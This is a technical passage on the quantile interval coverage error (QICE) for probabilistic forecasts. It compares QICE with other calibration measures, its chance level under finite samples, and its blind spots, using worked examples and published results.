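| 1 (lowest) | 0.5 | 31.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 16.8 | 43.9 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 15.9 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 19.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 43.9 |
| 10 (highest) | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| **QICE** | **6.2** | **6.2** | **13.6** |

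The shares in the first column come from comparing the forecast's percentiles with the true distribution. The forecast's 90th percentile is x + 2.56. Because the true standard deviation is 1, only 0.5% of outcomes exceed this value, when 10% should. The 80th percentile is x + 1.68, and 4.6% of outcomes exceed it, so 4.1% fall between the two, in the ninth interval. The other shares are computed the same way.

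The forecasts with the doubled spread and the shifted mean have the same average negative log-likelihood (NLL) and, to one decimal, the same QICE. But the doubled spread produces a hump in the middle of the ten shares, while the shifted mean produces a slope. Their PICPs also differ, at 99.99% and 87%. Computing QICE already produces the ten shares, and reporting them would show much more about what is wrong with the model than their average gap does.

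When the outcomes have two peaks, 88% of them fall in the second and ninth intervals and almost none in the middle four. This prediction has the same Gaussian NLL as the true distribution, whose QICE is zero. Han and colleagues recommend QICE especially for distributions with several peaks.

### Distance from a flat histogram

For a continuous prediction, an outcome falls in interval m exactly when its probability integral transform (PIT) lies between (m − 1)/M and m/M. The shares rₘ are therefore the bar heights of a PIT histogram with M bins, and QICE is the average absolute difference between these heights and 1/M.

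Statisticians often measure the difference between two sets of shares by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps. Here it is the smallest share of outcomes that would have to move to another interval to make the histogram flat. Since QICE divides the whole sum by M,

QICE = (2/M) × total variation distance.

With ten intervals, the share of outcomes that would have to move is five times the QICE. It is 31% for the forecast with the doubled spread and 68% for the single normal on two peaks. On the Naval dataset, Han and colleagues report an average QICE of 12.5% for MC dropout, which varies its predictions by randomly switching off parts of a network, and 0.8% for their own diffusion model. These correspond to moving 62.5% and 4% of the outcomes.

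QICE is highest when every outcome lands in the same interval. With 10 intervals, 90% of the outcomes would then have to move to even out the coverage, and QICE is 18%. For M intervals, the maximum is 2(M − 1)/M², which is 9.5% for 20 intervals, so scores with different numbers of intervals are not directly comparable. The scale also makes errors look small, since a QICE of 5% with 10 intervals means that a quarter of the outcomes are in the wrong intervals.

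A model that outputs nearly the same value in every sample has a QICE of about 16%, because almost all outcomes fall below its 10th or above its 90th percentile. (This assumes that at least 10% of outcomes fall on each side.) *DiffPTS* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on forecasting time series with diffusion models, reports values close to this for TimeDiff, an earlier model it uses as a baseline. TimeDiff's QICE is between 13.4% and 15.5% on all nine datasets. On hourly data from an electricity transformer it is 14.9%, which implies that about 95% of outcomes fall outside the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles, if each of the eight intervals inside that range holds less than its 10% share. Two other scores in the paper support this reading. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of a prediction with no spread equals its absolute error, and TimeDiff's CRPS and mean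 absolute error on these data are nearly equal, at 0.465 and 0.479.

### Probabilistic calibration error

QICE stays the same if one shuffles the ten shares, because the formula compares each share with 10% separately. The probabilistic calibration error (PCE), which Dheur and Ben Taieb use, compares cumulative shares, so the order matters. For each of M equally spaced levels αⱼ, they find the share F̂(αⱼ) of PIT values that are at most αⱼ, and compute

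PCE = (1/M) Σⱼ |αⱼ − F̂(αⱼ)|.

Suppose that the ten intervals alternately contain 15% and 5% of outcomes. Each share is 5 points from the ideal 10%, so QICE is 5%. QICE is also 5% if the five lowest intervals contain 15% each and the five highest 5% each. In the alternating case, the cumulative share is 5 points too high at the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% levels and correct at the others, so PCE over the ten levels from 10% to 100% is 2.5%. In the other case, the excess grows to 25 points at the 50% level and then shrinks, and PCE is 12.5%.

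QICE depends only on how many outcomes would have to change intervals to make the coverage even, while PCE also depends on how far they would have to move. Dheur and Ben Taieb point out that PCE approximates the 1-Wasserstein distance between the PIT values and a uniform distribution, which is the least total movement that would turn one into the other. In both examples a quarter of the outcomes have to change intervals. In the alternating case each moves by one interval, or 10 points of probability, so the distance is a quarter of 10%, or 2.5%. When all the surplus is in the lower half, the outcomes move five intervals on average, so the distance is a quarter of 50%, or 12.5%.

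Dheur and Ben Taieb note that some earlier papers square the gaps. A gap of 5 points at every level then gives an error of 0.25% instead of 5%, so readers need to know which version a paper uses before comparing values.

### Centred intervals

Other measures use intervals centred on the median. For each value of α, the *QuantileCalibrationError* function in the TorchUncertainty software library finds the share of outcomes between the quantiles at levels (1 − α)/2 and (1 + α)/2. This share should equal α, and by default the function averages the absolute difference between the two over 15 values of α. Users can instead square the differences or report only the largest one.

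In a centred interval, a shortage of observations on one side can be offset by a surplus on the other, which is Han and colleagues' objection to PICP. The next table compares the three measures, in percent. PCE uses the levels 10%, 20%, …, 100%, and the centred measure uses 20%, 40%, …, 100% so that its intervals end at the same boundaries.

| Shares or forecast | QICE | PCE | Centred intervals |
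|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating 15% and 5% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Five of 15%, then five of 5% | 5.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Doubled spread | 6.2 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Mean 0.80 too high | 6.2 | 21.0 | 8.5 |
| One normal for two peaks | 13.6 | 12.8 | 25.6 |

Both invented sets of shares get a perfect score on the centred measure, because every interval with 15% has a mirror image with 5%. The centred measure penalizes a wrong spread more than a wrong mean, while PCE penalizes a wrong mean more. The shifted mean has a higher PCE than the single normal for two peaks, but the single normal has more than twice the QICE of the shifted mean. This is because a shifted mean moves many outcomes a long way in the same direction, while the outcomes around the two peaks mostly need to move to nearby intervals. QICE is the best of the three measures when the main concern is the shape of the distribution, and PCE is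 better when it is bias.

### The rank histogram

Weather forecasters made a similar check long before QICE, using ensembles of forecasts from repeated simulations. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) describes the rank histogram, also called the Talagrand diagram, which dates from the 1990s. For each forecast, forecasters rank the observed value among the ensemble members. With S members there are S + 1 possible ranks, from below all members to above all of them. If the observation behaves like another member of the ensemble, all ranks are equally likely, and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation.

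Grouping neighbouring ranks gives the intervals of QICE. An ensemble with 99 members has 100 ranks, and ten groups of ten ranks correspond to the ten intervals. QICE summarizes the grouped histogram in one number, whereas forecasters usually look at the histogram itself. According to Allen and colleagues, a U, an inverted U and a triangle in a rank histogram mean the same as a U, a hump and a slope in a PIT histogram. Averaging the gaps, as QICE does, removes these distinctions. Dheur and Ben Taieb make a similar point about PCE, and plot the cumulative share of PIT values against the level to show where a model is miscalibrated.

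### Differences between published definitions

Several later papers credit QICE to Han and colleagues but call it the "quantile interval calibration error". They include *DistPred* (Liang, Zhang and Yuan, 2024) and three 2026 papers on time series: *Parametric Prior Mapping Framework for Non-stationary Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, *TimeES*, and a paper by Ye and colleagues. The three time-series papers print the original formula, so only the name differs.

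The new name is easy to confuse with "quantile calibration error", or QCE, which already refers to several other measures. TorchUncertainty uses it for the centred-interval measure. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) describes a QCE by Küppers and colleagues for models that predict a mean and a standard deviation. This QCE groups test points by predicted standard deviation, then finds how often the squared error divided by the predicted variance stays below a threshold from the chi-squared distribution within each group. For a level of 90% the threshold is 2.71, which corresponds to an error of at most 1.645 standard deviations. Outcomes within that limit are the ones inside the centred 90% interval of a normal prediction, so this QCE is a centred-interval error computed group by group.

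*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses the name QCE for another measure, which requires the coverage of a quantile to be right for each predicted value of that quantile. The paper also computes PCE in two ways for forecasts several steps ahead. Suppose that at every level, the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile is 5 percentage points too high one step ahead and 5 points too low two steps ahead. Pooling the signed errors gives a PCE of zero, but computing PCE for each step and then averaging gives 5%. The paper proves that the pooled value is never larger than the averaged one. QICE can also be computed either way, and its usual formula pools all test points.

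Some descriptions of QICE don't match its formula. In *Neural-Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*, Shimizu, Fukumizu and Sejdinovic (2024) write that they divide the samples into "equally spaced" bins. Taken literally, this means bins of equal width, which should not contain equal shares of outcomes. With ten equal-width bins between −3 and 3, a correct standard normal prediction would have 23% of outcomes in each of the two central bins and 0.7% in each of the two outermost, for a QICE of 7.4%. Shimizu and colleagues report values below 1% on several datasets, so they almost certainly used bins with equal numbers of samples, as Han and colleagues did.

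Liang and colleagues describe QICE as the average difference between predicted and true quantiles, which nobody could compute on real data because the true quantiles are unknown. Their printed formula also has the same two boundaries for every interval m, and it tests whether the prediction lies between them, when it should test the outcome. If every interval were the central 95% interval, each share would be near 95% and QICE would be near 85%, far above its maximum of 18%. Their text also defines QICE correctly in words, and they presumably computed that version.

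A smaller flaw in the original formula is that each interval includes both its boundaries, so an outcome exactly on the boundary between two intervals counts in both. This hardly matters for continuous data, but with whole numbers or ratings, many samples can be equal to each other and to the outcome. In the extreme case, a model is certain of the correct value for every input, so all its boundaries equal the outcome. Every outcome then counts towards all ten intervals, each share is 100%, and the formula gives a QICE of 90% for a perfect prediction. Rank histograms avoid this problem by assigning tied observations a rank at random, and an implementation of QICE could do the same.

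The treatment of outcomes outside the range of the samples can matter more. Han and colleagues guarantee that every outcome falls in some interval, so the lowest and highest intervals must be open-ended. But their formula gives every interval a lower and an upper boundary, and a programmer could easily use the smallest and largest samples as the outermost boundaries. Outcomes beyond them would not be counted, which would favour overconfident models. With 100 samples from the correct distribution, this affects only about 2% of outcomes (2 in 101). For a model that predicts half the true standard deviation, it would lower QICE from 6.4% to about 4%. A model with no spread at all would score 10% instead of 16%, better than the single normal for two peaks.

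Ye and colleagues use 100 samples per prediction. They print the formula with two boundaries for each interval and don't state how they treat outcomes outside the sampled range, but we can infer this from their results. TimeDiff's CRPS and absolute error differ by 0.014, which suggests that its samples have a standard deviation of only about 0.025, if they are roughly normal. A hundred such samples would extend about 0.06 on either side of their mean, and the average error is 0.48, so most outcomes must fall outside the sampled range. If the code dropped these outcomes, every interval would contain less than 10% of the total and QICE would be just under 10%. The reported QICE is 14.9%, so the code almost certainly counts them in the outermost intervals, as Han and colleagues intended.

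## How the test set, the samples and the bins change the score

According to Han and colleagues, a model that predicts the true distributions should reach a QICE of zero given enough samples and outcomes. On a small test set, even such a model has a QICE of several percent. For the same model, the score also changes with the number of samples per prediction, the number of intervals, repeated outcome values and dependence between outcomes.

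### The score of a perfect model

Suppose that a model predicts the true distribution for every input and that the N test outcomes are independent. Each outcome then has probability p = 1/M of landing in any given interval, so the number of outcomes in an interval follows a binomial distribution with mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). The share rₘ has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). This share is approximately normal, and the average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations. The expected gap is the same for all M intervals, so the expected QICE of a perfect model, its chance level, is

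√(2p(1 − p)/(πN)).

With ten intervals, the expected coverage error of a perfectly calibrated model is about 0.24/√N for N test outcomes. This gives 2.4% for 100 outcomes, 0.76% for 1,000 and 0.24% for 10,000, so halving the error takes four times as many outcomes. The approximation is close even on small test sets. For 51 outcomes it gives 3.35%, and the exact binomial calculation gives 3.33%.

A perfect model's score also varies from one test set to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.06/√N, or a quarter of the chance level. The invented example in the previous section had 200 outcomes and a QICE of 2.7%. With 200 outcomes, the chance level is 1.7% and the standard deviation is 0.4 points, so the score is suspiciously high, although a perfect model would average more than half of it.

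### The 2022 experiment against the chance level

Han and colleagues first reported QICE on ten regression datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) machine learning repository, ranging from 308 rows (Yacht) to 515,345 (Year). For most datasets, they made 20 random splits, training on 90% of the rows and testing on the other 10%; they made five splits for Protein and one for Year. They compared their diffusion model, CARD, with four older methods: MC dropout, PBP (which treats a network's weights as uncertain), Deep Ensembles (which combines several networks) and GCDS (a generative network that outputs samples). They ran all four themselves to compute QICE for each.

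The table sets their average QICE values, in percent, beside the chance level from the formula.

| Dataset | Test points | Chance level | PBP | MC dropout | Deep Ensembles | GCDS | CARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 31 | 4.30 | 6.93 | 10.33 | 7.22 | 5.01 | 8.03 |
| Boston | 51 | 3.35 | 3.50 | 3.82 | 3.37 | 11.73 | 3.45 |
| Energy | 77 | 2.73 | 6.54 | 5.22 | 3.62 | 7.41 | 4.91 |
| Concrete | 103 | 2.36 | 2.52 | 4.17 | 2.68 | 10.49 | 2.30 |
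| Wine | 160 | 1.89 | 2.22 | 2.79 | 2.37 | 3.13 | 3.39 |
| Kin8nm | 819 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 7.73 | 0.92 |
| Power | 957 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Naval | 1,193 | 0.69 | 4.06 | 12.50 | 6.64 | 5.76 | 0.80 |
| Protein | 4,573 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.82 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 0.71 |
| Year | about 51,500 | 0.11 | 2.96 | 2.43 | 2.56 | 1.61 | 0.53 |

On Boston, an average over 20 splits has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Deep Ensembles, CARD and PBP are all within that distance of the chance level, so their order means nothing. The spread across splits also matches chance. CARD's standard deviation on Boston is 0.83 points, and a perfect model's would be 0.84. (The reported standard deviation for Deep Ensembles is 0.00, which is hardly possible with 20 test sets of 51 outcomes and is probably a misprint.)

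These three models may still be miscalibrated, because noise and true errors do not simply add up. If every interval had a true error of one percentage point, the expected score on 51 outcomes would rise only from the chance level of 3.35% to about 3.45%. With true errors of two points, it would be about 3.7%. MC dropout's score of 3.82% is only half a point above the chance level, but it suggests a true error of a little over two points per interval. Noise matters much less on larger test sets. CARD's 0.71% on Protein is twice the chance level there, and the true errors that would produce it average about 0.7 points.

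Han and colleagues count the datasets on which each method has the lowest QICE, and CARD wins five of the ten. On Boston, Concrete, Power and Wine, the two best methods differ by less than two standard errors, which is too little to count as a win. CARD's leads on Kin8nm, Naval, Protein and Year are much larger than the noise, and so are the leads of Deep Ensembles on Energy and GCDS on Yacht. CARD's QICE on Year is the lowest of any method at 0.53%, but it is still five times the chance level, so CARD's distributions are wrong there. The same fault would raise the expected score on Boston by only about 0.03 percentage points.

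Averaging the score over 20 splits makes it more precise but does not lower the chance level, because the formula takes absolute values within each split. With ten-fold cross-validation, each row serves as a test point once. An evaluator could then pool the 506 PIT values for Boston and compute the ten shares once, which would lower the chance level from 3.35% to about 1.1%.

Han and colleagues also tested CARD on eight artificial tasks with known distributions, each with 2,048 test points and 1,000 samples per prediction. The chance level is 0.53%, and CARD scored between 0.48% and 0.55% on four of the tasks. They reasonably cite values far below 1% as a sign that QICE behaves sensibly, but the comparison with chance is stronger evidence, because no model can score lower than chance on average. CARD scored 0.60% to 0.71% on the three tasks with several peaks, slightly above chance, and 1.31%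 on the hardest task.

Comparing the QICE with its chance level also helps avoid explaining noise. In one run on a task whose outcomes lie on a circle, the QICE was 0.62%, less than one standard deviation above the chance level, so chance could account for the whole pattern of gaps. Han and colleagues attributed the largest gap, in the fifth interval, to the lack of outcomes between the two peaks. But if the model is correct, the fifth interval should contain 10% of outcomes on average, whatever the shape of the distribution.

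### Testing a score against simulated perfect models

A simulation can test whether a model's QICE is higher than a perfect model would get by chance. If the predictions are continuous, the evaluator can draw N uniform random numbers, count how many fall in each of ten equal bins, compute the QICE, and repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated scores at least as high as the real one. As a rule of thumb, about 5% of perfect models exceed 0.34/√N, a threshold of 4.8% for one test set of 51 outcomes and 1.1% for 1,000. If the real score is an average over several splits, the evaluator should simulate that average instead of a single score.

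For a model that outputs S samples, a better simulation draws one extra sample per input and treats it as the outcome. Running the ordinary QICE code on these artificial outcomes gives the score the model would get if its predictions were exactly right. That score includes any distortion from the number of samples, the interpolation of quantiles or repeated values. Using each of the S + 1 samples in turn as the outcome gives many artificial test sets without further sampling, which matters for slow models such as diffusion models.

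Pearson's goodness-of-fit test is a standard alternative. It squares the difference between the observed and expected count in each interval, divides by the expected count and sums the results. For the invented example with 200 outcomes, the statistic is 21.7. A perfect model would exceed this value about 1% of the time, and would exceed the QICE of the same counts between 1% and 2% of the time. A high p-value means only that the test set is too small to reveal a fault, as the Boston scores illustrate.

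### The number of intervals

The choice of ten intervals also affects how much of a score is noise. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) studies this effect for the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which, like QICE, is a mean of absolute deviations. To compute ENCE, an evaluator sorts the test points by predicted standard deviation, divides them into bins of equal size, and averages the bins' relative gaps between typical predicted and typical actual error.

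Pernot found that the ENCE of a calibrated model grows with the square root of the number of bins. With more bins, each bin holds fewer points, so its statistics are noisier, and taking absolute values prevents the noise from cancelling. In a simulation with 5,000 points and perfect predictions, 36 bins gave an ENCE of 5%. When the predictions were clearly wrong, the ENCE stayed constant for small numbers of bins because all the deviations had the same sign. It began to grow only when the noise became as large as the real error.

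Pernot then examined real data, starting with 13,885 predicted molecular energies. The researchers who made the predictions had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins and called it low. Pernot computed the ENCE for many bin numbers, fitted a straight line against the square root of the number of bins, and took the intercept, which should be zero for a calibrated model. It was 1.9%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so more than half of the reported error was noise but a real error remained. For two materials datasets that had already been recalibrated, the intercepts were 6% and 7%. Pernot recommends comparing measures like the ENCE only when the binning is identical. He kept at least 30 points in every bin, whereas the Boston test sets have about five outcomes per interval.

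A perfect model's QICE falls as M grows, but only because the target share 1/M shrinks too. A fairer comparison uses the share of outcomes that would have to move to make the histogram flat, which is M/2 times the QICE. For a perfect model, this share is about √((M − 1)/(2πN)), so it grows roughly with the square root of the number of intervals, as in Pernot's result. The table shows both quantities, in percent, for 1,000 outcomes. The last two columns give the exact values, without noise, for the running example's forecast with doubled spread.

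| Intervals | Perfect model: QICE | Perfect model: share to move | Doubled spread: QICE | Doubled spread: share to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.01 | 2.5 | 12.3 | 30.8 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 30.8 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 32.3 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 32.2 |

Extra intervals add noise and almost no information when the fault is a doubled spread, but they are needed to measure other faults fully. When a single normal distribution is used for outcomes with two separate peaks, the share of outcomes counted as misplaced is 49% with five intervals and 68% with ten, because the wider intervals hide part of the gap between the peaks. Ten intervals is a reasonable compromise for test sets of a thousand or more, and five would be better for a set the size of Boston's.

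Pernot could not use the square-root law itself as a baseline for ENCE, because the law's constant depends on the distribution of the errors in each dataset. The chance level of QICE depends only on N and M, because the PIT of a perfect continuous prediction is uniform for any data. An evaluator can therefore compare a QICE directly with its chance level, without Pernot's fitted line.

Predicted probabilities for yes-or-no events raise the same issue. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, prove that binned calibration errors have a "noise floor". If the bins become ever narrower while the number of outcomes per bin stays limited, a perfect model's expected error never approaches zero, however large the dataset. They add that the choice of bins is fairly arbitrary and lets an analyst change the result, on purpose or by accident.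 Their alternative sorts the predictions, keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and predicted probabilities, and takes the largest total. This needs no bins, and its distribution for a perfect model is known. The equivalent for PIT values is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative share of PIT values and the level. On a large test set, a perfect model's statistic exceeds 1.36/√N about 5% of the time.

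### Quantiles from a limited number of samples

When a model outputs samples, the evaluator can only estimate its quantiles. If the model is again perfect and draws S samples per input, the outcome behaves like one more sample, so the chance that it lies below the kth smallest sample is k/(S + 1). Common software, including the Python library NumPy by default, puts the quantile at level α at position 1 + (S − 1)α in the sorted list and interpolates linearly between neighbours. With 100 samples, the 10th percentile is at position 10.9, so the chance that an outcome lies below it is about 10.9/101, or 10.8%. The chance is also about 10.8% for the top interval, and about 9.8% for each of the eight inner intervals.

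More test outcomes do not remove this error. With S samples, a perfect model's QICE on a very large test set approaches 0.32/(S + 1), which is 1.5% for 20 samples, 0.32% for 100 and 0.03% for 1,000. On 1,000 outcomes, using 100 samples raises the expected score by only about 0.06 percentage points, because the noise from the finite test set is much larger.

The estimated quantiles are slightly too close to the median, so every model looks more overconfident than it is. This can raise QICE by up to 0.3 points for an overconfident model and lower it by as much for a model whose distributions are too wide. With 99 samples, the evaluator can use the 10th, 20th, …, 90th smallest as boundaries, which gives each interval a probability of exactly 10%. With any other number of samples S, interpolating at position (S + 1)α for the quantile at level α nearly removes the error.

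Recent forecasting papers commonly use 100 samples, and some of the differences they report are smaller than this error. *Parametric Prior Mapping Framework for Non-stationary Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* compares its model, PPM, with seven others. On ETTh1, hourly data from an electricity transformer, PPM has the lowest QICE at 1.481%, ahead of the diffusion model NsDiff at 1.564%. On the similar dataset ETTh2, PPM's 2.011% is slightly behind the 1.955% of TMDM, another diffusion model. If both models' predictions are too narrow, or both too wide, sampling error shifts the two scores alike and the gap stays the same. If one model is too narrow and the other too wide, sampling error can shift the gap by up to 0.6 percentage points and reverse the order. PPM's lead on electricity consumption, 2.435% against 3.775% for the next best model, is too large for sampling error to explain.

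*Beyond Static Uncertainty* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also uses 100 samples, but its QICE compares the coverage at nine levels from 10% to 90% with those levels. If coverage at a level means the share of outcomes below that quantile, this is a version of the probabilistic calibration error, and its values are not comparable with those of Han and colleagues. With linear interpolation, a perfect model would then score 0.44% on a very large test set. The paper's best model scores 1.42% to 1.71% in four settings, and a variant with a different network for the predicted spread scores 1.83% to 2.18%. The gaps of about 0.4 points are the same size as the possible sampling error.

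Sampling error also affects the coverage of 95% intervals. With 100 samples and linear interpolation, a perfect model's interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile covers only about 93% of outcomes. Wang and colleagues report 94.1% to 94.7% for their best model and 93.1% to 93.9% for the variant, and treat the values closest to 95% as the best. If they used linear interpolation, as is usual, the variant's coverage is closer to a perfect model's, and the best model's intervals are slightly too wide.

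### Repeated outcome values

The chance level assumes that outcomes are continuous. When they are whole numbers or ratings, a model can assign the right probability to every value and still get a poor QICE. Suppose the outcome is the roll of a fair die and the model predicts a uniform density from 0.5 to 6.5. This gives each face the correct probability of one sixth, but the PIT can take only six values: 0.08, 0.25, 0.42, 0.58, 0.75 and 0.92. Six of the ten intervals each receive 16.7% of outcomes and four receive none, so the QICE is 8.0% on any large test set.

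The evaluator can fix this by spreading the ties out at random. In the die example, adding a uniform random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each outcome makes the PIT uniform. If the model's samples are also whole numbers, ranking ties at random, as rank histograms do, has the same effect. The outcomes in the Wine dataset are whole-number ratings, and no method matches the chance level on it, so part of the excess may come from the ratings rather than the models.

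Tied uncertainties cause a separate problem for measures that sort test points by predicted uncertainty. Pernot (2023), in *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, returned to the 13,885 molecular energies, this time with uncertainties recalibrated by fitting a step function. This left only 138 distinct uncertainty values, so the order of tied points and their assignment to bins were arbitrary. In the worst case, with tied points sorted by the size of their errors, the ENCE with 15 bins rose from 0.05 to 0.13. Random reordering changed the ENCE little, but the data passed Pernot's calibration test in about 8% of the random orders after failing it in their original order. He suggests that researchers report how much reordering affects their results. Ordinary QICE doesn't sort the test points, so ties don't affect it, but they would affect a QICE computed separately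 for groups of similar predicted uncertainty.

### Outcomes that depend on one another

In time series, neighbouring outcomes are not independent, so a perfect model's histogram can be much rougher than the binomial formula implies. *Assessing the Reliability of Ensemble Forecasting Systems under Serial Dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) demonstrates this with an artificial series in which each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus fresh random noise. A forecast made ten steps ahead cannot anticipate the ten random shocks in between, and nine of those shocks also affect the next value forecast ten steps ahead. When the shocks are mostly positive, several outcomes in a row land in the upper intervals.

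Bröcker made perfect forecasts of seven samples each for 100 time points. For forecasts made one step ahead, the rank histogram was reasonably flat. For forecasts made ten steps ahead, it was much rougher, and Pearson's test wrongly rejected them with a p-value of 0.0019. He proves that for a perfect forecast made L steps ahead, the ranks of outcomes at least L steps apart are independent, provided that the forecaster knows all earlier outcomes and forecasts. A valid test therefore only needs to estimate correlations between ranks up to L − 1 steps apart. Correcting for these correlations raised the p-value to 0.72. In 1,000 further simulations with 400 time points each, the corrected p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for perfect forecasts, while the uncorrected ones were too often small.

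The same dependence raises the chance level of QICE, because the effective number of outcomes is smaller than the number scored. PPM predicts 192 hours ahead on ETTh1, which has seven variables and 14,307 hourly rows. If a fifth of the rows form the test set and the evaluator scores a forecast starting at every hour, there are about 3.6 million scored values. If these were independent, the chance level would be about 0.01%. But the test period contains only about 15 non-overlapping windows of 192 hours. If all values of a variable within a window moved together, there would be about 105 independent outcomes and the chance level would be 2.3%, above PPM's score. The actual chance level is somewhere between these extremes, and without an estimate of the dependence nobody can tell whether the 0.08-point gap between PPM and NsDiff is meaningful.

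PPM's scores are averages over five runs, and Wang and colleagues report standard deviations over six random seeds on the same data splits. Those deviations show how much a score depends on the random start of training. They leave out the variation from testing on a different period, which may well be larger. To estimate that variation, an evaluator can resample whole blocks of time at least as long as the forecast horizon and recompute the difference in QICE between the two models each time.

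## What a perfect coverage score leaves undetected

With enough outcomes, a model that predicts the true distributions has a quantile interval coverage error (QICE) of zero. So do many models that predict the wrong distributions, including some that are wrong at nearly every input.

### A forecast that ignores the input

In the running example, the forecaster who ignores x always predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the distribution of all outcomes pooled. The predicted quantile at any level p is therefore the same for every input, and a fraction p of all outcomes fall at or below it. Each of the ten intervals contains exactly 10% of outcomes, so QICE is zero. The probability integral transform (PIT) is uniform, so the probabilistic calibration error is also zero and the 95% interval covers exactly 95% of outcomes.

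The forecast is badly wrong at particular inputs. Its 90th percentile is 1.81, but 3.5% of outcomes exceed that value when x = 0 and 57% exceed it when x = 2. Its central 90% interval, from −2.33 to 2.33, covers 98% of outcomes at x = 0, 63% at x = 2 and 25% at x = 3.

Gneiting and colleagues use the term "climatological forecaster" for one who always reports the long-run distribution of outcomes, as a meteorologist could do without knowing anything about today's weather. In their simulation of 10,000 outcomes, this forecaster's central 50% and 90% intervals covered 51.3% and 90.7% of outcomes, almost the same as the correct forecast's. However, its intervals were 41% wider than the correct forecast's.

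The argument holds for any distribution of outcomes. If the training and test rows come from the same source and outcomes rarely repeat, predicting the nine deciles of the training outcomes for every test input will give a QICE close to its chance level. On the Protein dataset, this should be about 0.37%. Han and colleagues' diffusion model had the best QICE of the five methods they compared on that dataset, at 0.71%, so these constant predictions should score better than the trained model.

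Naive forecasts can also achieve good coverage on real data. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods for predicting the wind speed at a wind farm two hours ahead, on 5,136 forecasts. The simplest predicts that the speed will stay at its latest measured value, then adds the 19 most recent errors of that rule to get a range of outcomes. Its central 50% and 90% intervals covered 50.9% and 89.2% of outcomes. An autoregressive model, which fits a regression on past speeds, covered 55.6% and 90.4%, and their own more elaborate method covered 51.2% and 88.4%. Coverage alone gives no reason to prefer either statistical model to the naive rule.

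### Wrong responses to the input

A forecast that ignores x is one of a family of wrong forecasts with perfect coverage. Suppose a model predicts a normal distribution with mean bx, where b is any fixed number. Its error is y − bx = (1 − b)x + (y − x), which is normal with mean 0 and variance (1 − b)² + 1. If the model predicts this variance, its PIT is uniform when pooled over all inputs, and its QICE is zero for every b. The table gives four examples.

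| Prediction for input x | QICE | 90% interval: coverage at x = 0 | 90% interval: coverage at x = 2 | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean x, variance 1 (correct) | 0 | 90% | 90% | 1.42 |
| Mean 0, variance 2 | 0 | 98% | 63% | 1.77 |
| Mean 2x, variance 2 | 0 | 98% | 63% | 1.77 |
| Mean −x, variance 5 | 0 | 100% | 37% | 2.22 |

The last forecast gets the direction of the relationship backwards, predicting low outcomes where the actual outcomes are high. Its intervals are wide enough that its average coverage is still correct.

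The third forecast in the table exaggerates every departure from the average. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) study this fault in weather ensembles in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* They show that the rank histogram can be flat even when each ensemble member varies too much over the long run. The true state then tends to lie among the least extreme members whenever the forecast departs clearly from the average. Likewise, at x = 2 the third forecast predicts outcomes around 4, and 57% of the actual outcomes fall in its lowest interval.

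According to Dirkson and Buehner, weather centres rely heavily on rank histograms and on comparing ensemble spread with average error, and they often tune their ensembles using only that comparison. This can lead them to adjust the spread when the mean is wrong. Suppose a model predicts mean 2x with variance 1. Its PIT histogram is U-shaped, which forecasters usually read as a sign that the spread is too small. Doubling the variance makes the histogram flat and QICE zero, but the original spread was correct and the mean still responds too strongly to x.

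### Errors that cancel

A second forecaster in the same simulation study knows x but adds a random error. Gneiting and colleagues call this forecaster unfocused. Its prediction is an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted up or down by 1, depending on a coin toss. In a regression model, an irrelevant feature that splits the inputs in half could determine the direction of the shift.

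The errors cancel exactly. Let z = y − x, which is standard normal. When the copy is shifted up, the predicted cumulative probability at z is U(z) = ½[Φ(z) + Φ(z − 1)]. When the copy is shifted down, the probability is D(z) = ½[Φ(z) + Φ(z + 1)]. These are the same curve shifted by 1, because D(z − 1) = ½[Φ(z − 1) + Φ(z)] = U(z). So if q is the upward-shifted forecast's quantile at level p, the downward-shifted forecast's quantile is q − 1. The probabilities that z falls below these quantiles are Φ(q) and Φ(q − 1). Their average is ½[Φ(q) + Φ(q − 1)] = U(q) = p, so the PIT is uniform.

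Within each half, outcomes are far from evenly spread across the intervals. When the copy is shifted up, 17.4% of outcomes fall in the lowest interval and 2.6% in the highest. When it is shifted down, these shares are reversed, so both intervals average 10% over the two halves. The central 90% interval covers 90% of outcomes in each half, with 9.0% falling outside on one side and 1.0% on the other. Checking that interval separately in each half would therefore not reveal the fault.

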